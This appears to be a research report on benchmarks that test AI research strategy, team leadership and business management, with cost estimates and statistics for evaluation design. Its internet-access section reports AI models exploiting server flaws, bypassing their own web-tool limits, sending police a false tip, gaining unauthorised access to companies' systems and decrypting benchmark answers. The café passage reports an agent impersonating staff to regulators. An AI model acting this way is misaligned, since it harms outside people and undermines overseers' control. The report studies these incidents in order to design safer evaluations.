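SnyderBench, a political-economy test by Hall and Myers, measures how well models choose research questions separately from how well they design studies. Hall and Myers gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, then had each model write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI graders and PhD candidates compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. For each pair, they picked the more convincing design and, separately, the study that would teach more about an important question.

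GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the comparisons. Almost all leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's papers on design, partly because they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one group but not another. But the graders still found most of the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

The comparison on design somewhat favours the models, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and research methods have improved since. Snyder has the advantage on questions, because the comparison used highly cited papers, the best of a long career, but counted a model's weaker proposals as much as its good ones.

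The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Random disagreement would push a model's score towards 50%, so it does not explain why the models lost, but it does make small differences between models hard to interpret. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality in political science may not be a clear enough target for a model. In AI research, a successful project can produce a measurable gain, which partly solves this problem, but an evaluator has to wait for the project to finish.

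### Dividing a budget and directing other agents

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026) gives an agent $500 to improve a language model and its scaffold. The agent pays for each use of the training, evaluation and data-generation services, so it has to decide how much to spend on each. It can check its balance at any time, run several experiments at once and cancel the unpromising ones. Claude Opus 5 did best of six models. Averaged over five benchmarks, it closed 48% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score from 17.67% to 50.33%, closing 40% of the gap.

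All of that money goes into one project, and the final score depends on both how well the agent budgets and how good its data and code are. An evaluator could isolate the effect of budgeting by running the same agent again with a fixed split, such as a third of the money for each purpose, and measuring how much worse it does.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) comes closer to dividing effort among projects. It describes a system that chooses which research directions to try within a budget of 1.5 million tokens. Its evaluation counts the attempts a system needs as well as its best score. A strategy benchmark could use the same measure, because an agent that gets the same result from four directions instead of ten has chosen better. *PrimeScientist* itself is a method for doing research, not a test of judgment.

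More tests exist of how well a model directs other agents. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji et al., 2026) gave a lead agent 41 office-type scenarios that it could not complete alone. The lead agent could read only text and open only some of the folders, so it had to create subagents to examine images, recordings and the remaining files. Every model tested as the lead agent directed the same pool of subagents, so differences in score came from the lead agent. The score is the share of tasks completed multiplied by an average of four management measures, such as whether each subagent got only the tools it needed. Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the tasks and averaged 80.6% on management, for a score of 60%.

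Fable 5 scored highest of the twelve models. All twelve gave their subagents too much access, and the subagents opened less than half of the files available to them. Limiting access matters for security, but it is a small part of leading research. A program can check the answers to the tasks, so the lead agent never has to judge whether an ambiguous result is convincing or settle a dispute about what to try next.

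Two other benchmarks focus on assigning work. One task in *MS-Eval* (2026) is to survey research papers. In the benchmark's reference plan, two subagents explore the material, five read one paper each, and two more produce a spreadsheet and a slide deck. In *DecisionBench* (2026), an agent can hand a subtask to any of ten other models after reading about their strengths and weaknesses.

### Running a business

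Business simulations add limited budgets and delayed results, which research leaders also face. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a simulated software company for 500 days with $1 million in starting cash. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, negotiates contracts and funds research projects that take days or weeks. It has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and social media posts.

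Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best run with more cash than they started with, and a program that follows fixed rules beat every model. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and attracted more customers than Fable 5, but it became more passive once it had built up cash and had lost all its customers partway through the simulation. *MerchantBench*, a simulated year of online selling, found similar problems. Some agents gradually stopped acting, and others kept reinforcing wrong assumptions through their own notes. The best set-up ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants.

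The start-up Andon Labs created the simulated vending-machine business described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* and has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Its Andon Café opened in Stockholm in April 2026, with an agent based on Google's Gemini handling almost everything except making and serving the coffee. By early May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported that the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

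The café has human staff, so it offers direct evidence about leadership. A barista quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* was happy with the pay but said the agent sent messages at all hours of the night and forgot holiday requests. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses without a human decision-maker. People still supervised the agent, though, since the company said it would have stepped in if the agent had offered a poor salary.

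The café's sales are weak evidence of good management, because many customers came out of curiosity about the AI and nobody ran the same café with a human manager for comparison. Epoch AI expects more tests like this one, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks. A case study can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for, such as the impersonation, but estimating how often an agent succeeds requires many case studies.

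### Practising a strategy game

Games produce results much faster. In EBR-bench, an agent plays the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times and takes notes, and only the better of its last two games counts. Before each game, it builds a deck of cards, and the strongest deck might make it possible to score twice as much as the weakest. The agent can therefore use the first eight games to try different decks, much as a research leader might fund a few small projects before committing to a large one.

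Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement in agents' play over as many as 30 games. The agents tried few kinds of deck, and in some cases used the same kind in every practice game.

Newer models have changed this result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives with ten games than with two in one setting. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 also improved substantially with practice. For another card game, Chen's *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (2026) found that leading models went from barely winning to winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting within months, though they won at most 20% at the hardest.

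GPT-6 Astra's scores on EBR-bench rose sharply when it discovered how to exploit a single card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used it too. Epoch AI banned the card, which makes the benchmark a better test of gradual learning. But a research leader should look for shortcuts like this, so the ban also removes some of what a test of strategy should reward.

The human baseline was cheap, at no more than $1,800 per person before bonuses, compared with $9,123 for an expert run in TasteVal. Thirteen people completed the experiment, at $30 an hour for up to 60 hours each. But a game has fixed rules and a known goal, so it can test whether an agent explores its options, but not whether the agent can tell which problems are worth solving.

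### Measuring the success of real projects

A direct test of research leadership would be to have an agent run a real research programme, then count how many of its projects succeed. But a leader may start only a few projects a year, and some take years to show their value. Luck also affects the results, since a sensible project can fail and a careless one can succeed. There is usually no record of what the rejected projects would have achieved.

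Suppose that 30% of the projects chosen by people succeed, and an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can raise this to 40%. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of projects needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

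where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.40, $n$ is about 356. The shadow evaluations allowed $3,000 of model usage per project, and at that price the 712 projects in both groups would cost about $2.1 million. If people also spent 50 hours reading the records of each project, at $119 an hour, this would add about $4.2 million.

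A larger improvement is much cheaper to detect.

| Success rates compared | Projects per group | Cost of both groups at $3,000 per project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 356 | $2.1 million |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | $558,000 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | $252,000 |

The formula assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, but one bad strategic decision can cause several projects in the same programme to fail. If each programme has $m$ projects whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the evaluator needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many projects. For ten projects per programme and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 680 projects, which raises the total cost to $4.1 million.

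Counting successes also treats them all as equal. If one project in a hundred is worth more than the other 99 together, a leader who finds it has done well even with a low success rate. A benchmark would need far more projects to measure that skill than to measure a success rate.

### Cheaper designs

An evaluator can have an agent forecast the outcomes of real projects instead of running new ones. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) built a test of this kind for eight social sciences, in which the task is to predict from a research pitch the tier of journal that later published the work. For AI research, the agent could instead predict whether the project met its goals.

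Suppose 30 of 100 projects succeed. A forecaster that gives every project a 30% chance is right on average but doesn't help anyone choose between them. A better forecaster might identify 50 projects with a 50% chance and 50 with a 10% chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), would fall only from 0.21 to 0.17, but a leader with money for only 50 projects could expect 25 successes instead of 15. The same 100 projects can test any number of models, as long as the results were not in their training data. The weakness of forecasting is that it covers only projects that somebody else proposed and funded.

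Replaying past decisions tests choices more directly. The agent gets the information a leader had on a given date and decides what to do next, as in LabBench. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes turning the operating histories of real cafés and shops into repeatable evaluations. The evaluator has to remove everything people learned after the decision, including hints in files edited later.

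Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Suppose a company reviewed 100 projects halfway through, stopped 40 and continued 60, of which 25 succeeded. If the agent would have stopped one of those 25, the evaluator can count that as a lost success. If it would have continued one of the 40, nobody knows what would have happened. The replay can show that an agent would have avoided some of the company's failures, but not that it would have saved a good project the company stopped. A company could get some of the missing outcomes by continuing 8 of the 40 at random and counting each result five times in the score. This would be expensive, but much less so than continuing all 40.

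Replays can also reduce the number of live tests. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) proposes a scheduler for scarce laboratory time that estimates each agent's performance from replays and early live results, and gives the most promising agents their full share of measurements first. An evaluator of research strategy could similarly reserve live projects for the few agents that do well in replays.

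In a short simulated programme, the evaluator can run every option in advance. For example, if there are ten training methods and each needs 100 GPU-hours for a full run, running them all takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or $2,500 at $2.50 an hour. The agent gets a budget of 300 GPU-hours, enough for three full runs, and can spend 10 hours at a time to see how a method's score develops. Since the results already exist, the agent sees them immediately, and testing another agent costs only model usage. The evaluator also knows what each rejected method would have achieved.

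Fifty programmes like this would cost $125,000 to prepare. They would test how an agent divides compute, when it stops and when it scales up, but the agent could only choose from the methods on the list. They would not test leadership, because such a test requires workers who make mistakes and disagree with each other.

### How much strategy matters for acceleration

The money would arguably be better spent on other tests. According to Owen's interviews, AI researchers spend most of their working day on engineering and debugging, and a few people can set the direction for many agents. Choosing better experiments also saves a lot of compute, with a multiplier of 2.3 for the best model in TasteVal, while raising the success rate of projects from 30% to 40% would produce only a third more successes from the same compute. On this view, developers can speed up research greatly while people keep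 making the strategic decisions, and the cheaper tests of engineering and experiment choice cover most of what forecasters need.

The reply is that the work people still do limits the total speed. If strategy and leadership take up a share $s$ of a programme's time and everything else becomes $k$ times faster, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If $s$ is 10% and everything else becomes 20 times faster, the programme becomes only 6.9 times faster, and no improvement in engineering could make it more than 10 times faster. Faster projects also require the same few leaders to make more decisions per month. A poor choice of direction can waste all the work that follows, as it did in the shadow evaluations.

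This limit matters more if the work has to wait for decisions. If people plan the next project while agents run the current one, the 10% adds little to the total time. The early stages of acceleration may therefore depend mostly on engineering and the choice of experiments. Strategy and leadership matter more for judging full automation. For example, Anthropic's threshold for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers includes those who choose the projects and lead the teams.

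## What a detailed research environment would require

To test whether an agent can choose projects and lead a team, an evaluator has to supply something like a research organisation, with old code, unfinished work, other people and a shared cluster. An agent's research environment is everything it works with during a test, from the data to the deadlines. Most benchmarks keep this environment small because every added detail costs money and adds a possible source of error to the score, so it helps to know which details change the results.

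### Evidence that details matter

METR has tried to measure how far its test tasks are from real work. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists 16 "messiness factors", and a task gets one point for each factor it has. For example, a task is "resource limited" if success depends on something the agent can use up and not replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. It has a "dynamic environment" if important things change even when the agent does nothing. It has a risk of irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work.

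METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on the same rubric. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their own TasteVal tasks at 7.5 on average and METR's first task set at about 3.7, slightly above METR's own figure. They say that the factors TasteVal lacks are among the most important in research at leading AI companies. The rubric weights every factor equally, so a task can score high without having the factors that matter most.

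On METR's software tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. If agents complete 60% of two-hour tasks with two factors, they would complete only about 36% of two-hour tasks with five. This may exaggerate the general effect of messiness, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time. Agents did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half.

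A more direct test is to remove one convenience and keep everything else the same. Jaffe and Sherburn did this on four TasteVal tasks by hiding the scoring function. The Researcher no longer had the validation data or any scores. Its instructions mentioned only that a hidden score existed, not how it was calculated.

| Researcher | Normal tasks | Hidden scoring | Share of multiplier kept (95% interval) |
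|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% (13–110%) |

Neither drop is statistically significant, since both intervals include 100%, but four tasks is a very small sample. If the intervals narrow with the square root of the number of tasks, the same result for Opus 5.0 on all eight tasks would be significant, with an interval of about 27% to 89%. The 24 extra runs would cost less than $7,000 in total if each cost as much as an Opus 5.5 run.

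Both models sensibly built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Hidden scoring therefore tests whether a researcher can build a good measure of progress, which the normal tasks do not. The human experts never attempted the hidden version, so the lower multipliers do not show that the models did worse than people would have under the same conditions.

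### The parts of the environment

The hours below are illustrative estimates for one environment built around an existing open-source project. TasteVal's tasks took about 30 hours each.

| Part | Ability it tests | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|
| Large codebase with its history | Finding relevant code and changing it without breaking other work | 120 |
| Records of past experiments | Learning from earlier results, including failures | 40 |
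| Shared compute with queues and faults | Setting priorities and recovering from problems | 100 |
| Colleagues | Asking useful questions, delegating and checking work | 120 |
| Changing goals | Replanning and abandoning work that no longer matters | 20 |
| No ready-made measure of success | Building a measure that predicts what matters | 40 |

A codebase of a million lines contains roughly 10 million tokens, at ten tokens per line, while TasteVal's Researcher could fit at most 200,000 in its context. An agent working in such a codebase has to search it and decide what to read. The change history helps because it can explain why a strange piece of code exists. It can also contain the answer to the task, so the evaluator has to end the history before the relevant change. Using a public project lowers the cost, but a model trained on the project may be more familiar with it than it would be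 with a company's private code.

An evaluator who has already run a benchmark can get records of experiments from it at little extra cost. Opus 5.5 alone proposed about 990 experiments in its 42 TasteVal runs, including the failures that published papers leave out. The records should contain some misleading failures, such as an idea that did badly only because of a bug. An agent will then miss a good method if it accepts every record, and waste its budget on repeats if it accepts none. If all the records come from agents, however, they will reflect the agents' habits, whereas a human team's notes would be messier in other ways.

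A simulated queue makes the agent wait behind other teams' jobs, so it has to decide what is urgent. Deliberate faults test whether it notices that a job has crashed or produced corrupted results. Introducing them at random would make comparisons between agents unfair. If each of 200 jobs has a 5% chance of a fault, an agent will meet 10 on average, but one agent could easily meet 6 and another 14. The evaluator can reduce the role of luck by scheduling the same faults for every agent. Accidental faults from the test's own software are a separate problem. TasteVal needed safeguards that restarted the Coder after errors at the model provider. Such errors blocked the Researcher or the Coder for more than 100 minutes in 0.8% of runs.

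Colleagues are the least developed part of such an environment. None of METR's tasks required agents to cooperate or compete with anyone. TasteVal has a limited version called the Liaison, a language model that reads a record of the Coder's work and answers the Researcher's questions about it. An answer takes a median of 15 seconds and costs $0.22. Humans used the Liaison in all 24 of their runs and asked a median of 28 questions. Models used it in only 69% of their runs, and asked a median of four questions in those runs. Models may have needed it less, or they may be worse at recognising when a question would help. To find out which, an evaluator could give one colleague a fact that the agent needs, for example that a dataset contains thousands of duplicates, and check whether the agent asks.

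Simulated colleagues could inflate the lead agent's score by being too helpful. A capable model playing a junior researcher might correct a bad plan without comment. TasteVal forbids its Coder from doing this, but a rule against all suggestions also removes the disagreements that a leader has to settle. A compromise is to specify in advance what each colleague knows, believes and tends to get wrong, and to have the same model play the colleagues for every agent tested. Even then, a language model playing a tired engineer with other priorities may be much easier to manage than a real engineer.

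Changing the goal requires little more than a message halfway through, such as news that the finished model must run on a phone. The timing can distort the result, because an agent that has progressed quickly has more work to lose. All agents should therefore get the message on the same date, and the scoring rules should set in advance how much credit agents get for work towards the old goal.

An evaluator can check whether a part of the environment adds anything by running the same agent with and without it. For example, if removing the colleagues doesn't change the agent's scores, including them does not test leadership.

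### What existing platforms provide

*InnovatorBench* has one of the more complete environments for AI research. Its 20 tasks come from 14 papers and cover six kinds of work: collecting, filtering and augmenting data, designing loss functions and rewards, and building scaffolds. *InnovatorBench* removes each paper's main idea and the full history of changes from the code. An agent has 42 actions for working with files, commands and web pages, and it can control several machines, including servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each.

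Commands run in the background, so the agent can start a long training run and do something else. On earlier platforms such as OpenHands, it had to wait for each command to finish. The environment can also save a snapshot of the files, the agent's context and the remaining time, then restart from that point. Snapshots let an evaluator test several agents from the same difficult point in a project. Agents should not be able to use snapshots freely, because they would have no reason to be careful if they could undo every mistake.

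A baseline scores about 0 and the reference solution 80. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24.0, GPT-5 12.0, GLM-4.5 11.9 and Kimi-K2 5.4. These are 2025 models, so their failures are now more useful than their scores. One agent had 21 hours left but stopped a training run that needed about 10 to look for something faster. Another used one GPU to serve a model, and 55 steps later started a training job that required all the GPUs on that machine. It had lost track of the first job, and the second ran out of memory. A two-hour task with one job at a time would not have revealed either problem.

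Agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, compared with 1.75 hours on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published papers. A run with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $33 on average, which presumably covers only model usage, since renting an eight-GPU server for 11 hours would cost $220 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

The environment still lacks most parts that involve strategy and leadership. The agent has no colleagues and gets a fixed goal. It can submit work for scoring up to four times and sees each score immediately, so it does not have to invent its own measure of success.

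### Replacing expensive experiments

An environment that covers months of research would be unaffordable if it had to run every experiment. The oldest solution is to run them all in advance and store the results in a table. Ying, Klein and colleagues did this in 2019 with NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. They trained about 423,000 small image-recognition networks, three times each at four training lengths, for a total of about five million results. A researcher could then test a search method in seconds on an ordinary computer.

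Such a table covers only the designs its makers listed. The networks in NAS-Bench-101 are built from small graphs with three kinds of operation, so an agent that invents a fourth kind finds no entry. Extending the list is expensive because each added setting multiplies the number of combinations. Five settings with four values each make 1,024 combinations, which cost $2,560 to run at one GPU-hour each and $2.50 per GPU-hour. Ten such settings make 1,048,576 combinations and cost $2.6 million.

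A table should also preserve the random variation between runs. If it always returns the average of several runs, the agent never has to judge whether an improvement is real or due to chance. The table can instead return one stored run at random, and a different one when the agent uses some of its budget to repeat the experiment.

A model trained on completed experiments can predict scores for combinations that nobody has run. However, it will return a plausible number even for a method unlike any in its training data, when it has no evidence to support the prediction. TasteVal's forecasting test showed that language models are still poor at this kind of prediction. Choosing the method with the highest predicted score makes the errors worse. Suppose 1,000 candidate methods all have a true score of 60, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest prediction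 will be about 66.5, so an agent that searches for the best score will select the largest overestimate and treat it as a discovery.

Replayed logs suit problems too large to reproduce, such as a failure on thousands of GPUs. The agent can ask for any chart or error message the engineers saved and then diagnose the problem. The logs contain only the measurements the engineers took and, like other replays, only the outcomes of repairs they tried, so an evaluator can score the agent's diagnosis but often not its proposed repair.

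All three substitutes fail when an agent does something original, which is most important for a research benchmark to detect. A mixed system largely avoids this problem. When the agent requests an experiment whose code and settings match a stored one, the system returns the stored result after a simulated delay. It runs all other experiments on real GPUs. The agent must not be able to identify stored results by how quickly they arrive, or it could learn which ideas the designers expected. The system should also deduct as much from the agent's GPU budget for a stored result as for a real run.

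### Access to the internet

Researchers routinely read papers and download data online, so a realistic environment would have internet access. However, benchmark answers leak onto the web. Papers and discussions had already published some of the answers to BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

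The more serious problem is that agents can affect people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude used software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, got data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide after being told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

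Anthropic found that the real-world impact was minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring stop such behaviour. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that many of these tasks were ambiguous or impossible to complete. Unclear goals and missing information are also what make a research environment realistic, so adding them while leaving the internet connected could increase the risk.

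The risk also arose outside Anthropic's own tests, when the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that normally limit a model's use for hacking were off, so the rate would probably be much lower in a research benchmark. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

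Disconnecting an environment from the internet is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and Anthropic then searched 481 million. A realistic simulation makes this kind of error more dangerous, because an agent that believes everything around it is simulated has less reason to hold back.

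A safer design gives the agent a frozen copy of the material it needs: papers up to a chosen date, software packages, public datasets and open models. The network should block everything else, and before each test the evaluator should check the block by trying to connect to outside sites from inside the environment. The frozen copy also reduces contamination. It may lack a paper that a good researcher would have found, which could make the results misleading, so the evaluator should record failed requests during trial runs and add what is missing. A filter that lets agents read live pages but not submit forms offers less protection, because some attacks on websites only require requesting a page at a specially written address.

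Monitoring can add a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A research benchmark should record a run that ends this way as a separate outcome, since scoring it as an ordinary failure would hide why it ended.

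### What companies would have to share

Universities can build most of these parts at a small scale, but they have to guess what research at a leading company looks like. The most useful material would be an internal codebase with its history, the full log of experiments for one finished project, and records of serious failures in large training runs. The discussions in which people chose between projects would be the most valuable for testing strategy but also the hardest to release, because they contain trade secrets and employees' private messages.

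Old material is easier for a company to share, since a project that ended two years ago may have lost most of its commercial value. But the project's methods may since have become public and entered the training data of newer models. If the company's own models have trained on the internal code, they would also have an advantage over competitors' models in the same test.

A company could instead keep the material and run the evaluator's test on its own computers. This would protect its secrets, but outsiders could not check the scoring or rerun the test. The company would also choose which projects to include, and it would have a reason to favor well-documented successes, which make better publicity than abandoned projects. Letting an outside evaluator draw projects at random from a complete list would reduce that bias.

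Statistics would be the easiest thing for a company to contribute. It could publish how long jobs wait in the queue, how often they fail, how many experiments a typical project involves and what share of projects it abandons. These figures wouldn't reveal its methods, but an outside group could use them to set realistic delays and faults in a simulated environment.

### A costed environment

In this sketch, an agent leads four simulated colleagues for six simulated weeks. The team works on an open-source training codebase and has to make a small language model more useful to a customer, who describes the need in words. The agent has 2,000 GPU-hours, a shared queue and a frozen library. After three weeks, the customer's needs change. Prices are the same as for TasteVal, at $119 for an hour of expert work and $2.50 for a GPU-hour.

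The evaluator trains 1,000 versions of the model in advance, twice each, at 10 GPU-hours per run. The agent sees the results for 300 of them at the start, as records of past experiments, and can request the rest. It has enough compute for 200 experiments of this size, and half of them are assumed to be covered by the evaluator's existing results. At the end, the evaluator uses the agent's final method to train a model four times as large, at 160 GPU-hours per run, and does this twice to reduce the effect of luck. An expert spends five hours judging how the agent ran the programme.

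| Cost of one agent run | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage, including colleagues' coding | 200 experiments at $7.50, about the same as in TasteVal | $1,500 |
| Colleagues' answers | 200 at $0.22 | $44 |
| New experiments | 100 at 10 GPU-hours | $2,500 |
| Final training | 2 runs of 160 GPU-hours | $800 |
| Expert grading | 5 hours | $595 |
| Total | | $5,439 |

Building the environment takes 600 hours, of which 440 go to the six parts and 160 to checking and trying to break the test. Three experts each work for 100 hours as a human baseline. They use the same colleagues, computing and grading as the agents, so the sketch includes the full $5,439 cost of an agent run for each expert, on top of $11,900 in pay. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the $5,439 includes the lead agent's model usage, which a person does not need.

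| Whole evaluation | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 600 hours | $71,400 |
| Stored results | 2,000 runs of 10 GPU-hours | $50,000 |
| Trial runs | 4 agent runs | $21,756 |
| Human baseline | 3 experts | $52,017 |
| Model evaluation | 5 models with 4 seeds each | $108,780 |
| Total | | $303,953 |

The least certain assumption is that the table can answer half of the requests. Running everything live would cost $5,000 in GPU time per run, or $135,000 for all 27 runs by agents and experts. The table saves money only if it answers at least 37% of requests. It would answer a smaller share than that for agents that edit the code a lot, so more inventive agents would cost more to test. Model usage could also be several times higher than assumed, because leading a team involves more reading than proposing experiments one at a time.

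About $300,000 buys one research programme, which is far too little for comparisons of project success rates that need hundreds of projects. Ten independent environments would cost about $3 million. A cheaper option is to reuse the code and stored results with a different customer, colleagues and selection of past records. Each variant would take 60 hours to build and cost $7,140. The variants would show whether an agent adapts its strategy to a new situation, but they would share a codebase, so an agent that happened to suit that codebase would do well in all of them.

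## Keeping a benchmark useful as models improve

The simulated research programme sketched above costs about $195,000 before the main evaluation begins. That comes to about $8,000 a month if the environment stays useful for two years, but about $33,000 a month if models outgrow it in six months. A benchmark can lose its value because models score too close to the maximum, because the answers have entered their training data, or because agents find ways to score well without doing the work.

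### How METR's time horizon reached its limit

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent can work by itself.

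METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task.

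To estimate $h$, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) considered even the larger suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times people need for them are more often guesses. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

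Suppose the suite has 30 tasks of 16 hours each and $\beta$ is 1. Under the formula, a model with a 64-hour horizon solves 24 of them on average, and a model with a 128-hour horizon solves about 27. Chance alone typically moves the first model's result by about two tasks, so even a doubling of the horizon is hard to detect. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

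Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more dependable than any single horizon.

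Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Longer tasks would extend the scale but make the human baseline expensive. The table shows the cost, assuming three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks and TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour.

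| Human time per task | Three attempts at one task | Thirty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,856 | $85,680 |
| 16 hours | $5,712 | $171,360 |
| 40 hours | $14,280 | $428,400 |
| 160 hours | $57,120 | $1,713,600 |

Failed human attempts would cost extra. If horizons double every four months, they grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months, so the evaluator would soon have to pay for month-long attempts. Asking experts to estimate the human time is much cheaper, and METR already does this for some tasks, but the estimates add the kind of error that ErnestScribbler measured.

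METR has extended the scale anyway, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that are more open-ended and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

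### Scores with a distant ceiling

To delay saturation, Jaffe and Sherburn required every TasteVal task to have a continuous score and a best achievable score far beyond the experts' results. In most tasks, the score can improve until it reaches a theoretical limit set by the data. In their published example about multilingual training text, a model's loss can fall until only the unpredictability of the text remains. They also required that experts be able to far exceed a naive solution within 40 GPU-hours, which leaves a range of scores for weaker models.

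Jaffe and Sherburn rejected a time-horizon measure because it needs a pass mark for every task and human baselines along the whole scale. Their compute multiplier needs only one human reference point because older models serve as the other reference points. Earlier scores also do not change when new models arrive.

Measures that require people to outperform agents under some conditions can fail even when the score has no ceiling. METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon" to summarise an agent's ability on optimisation problems such as those in RE-Bench. On four TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money, so Jaffe and Sherburn could not define its expenditure horizon within the budgets they tested.

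Even when models are far from a benchmark's ceiling, the differences between their scores can become small. Opus 5.5's final scores are only 14% above the experts', and as further gains get harder, evaluators may need more seeds to separate a real improvement from chance. The tasks can also become less relevant. Models could continue to improve at selecting training data long after other work, such as choosing problems, has become the main limit on AI research.

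### Keeping answers out of training data

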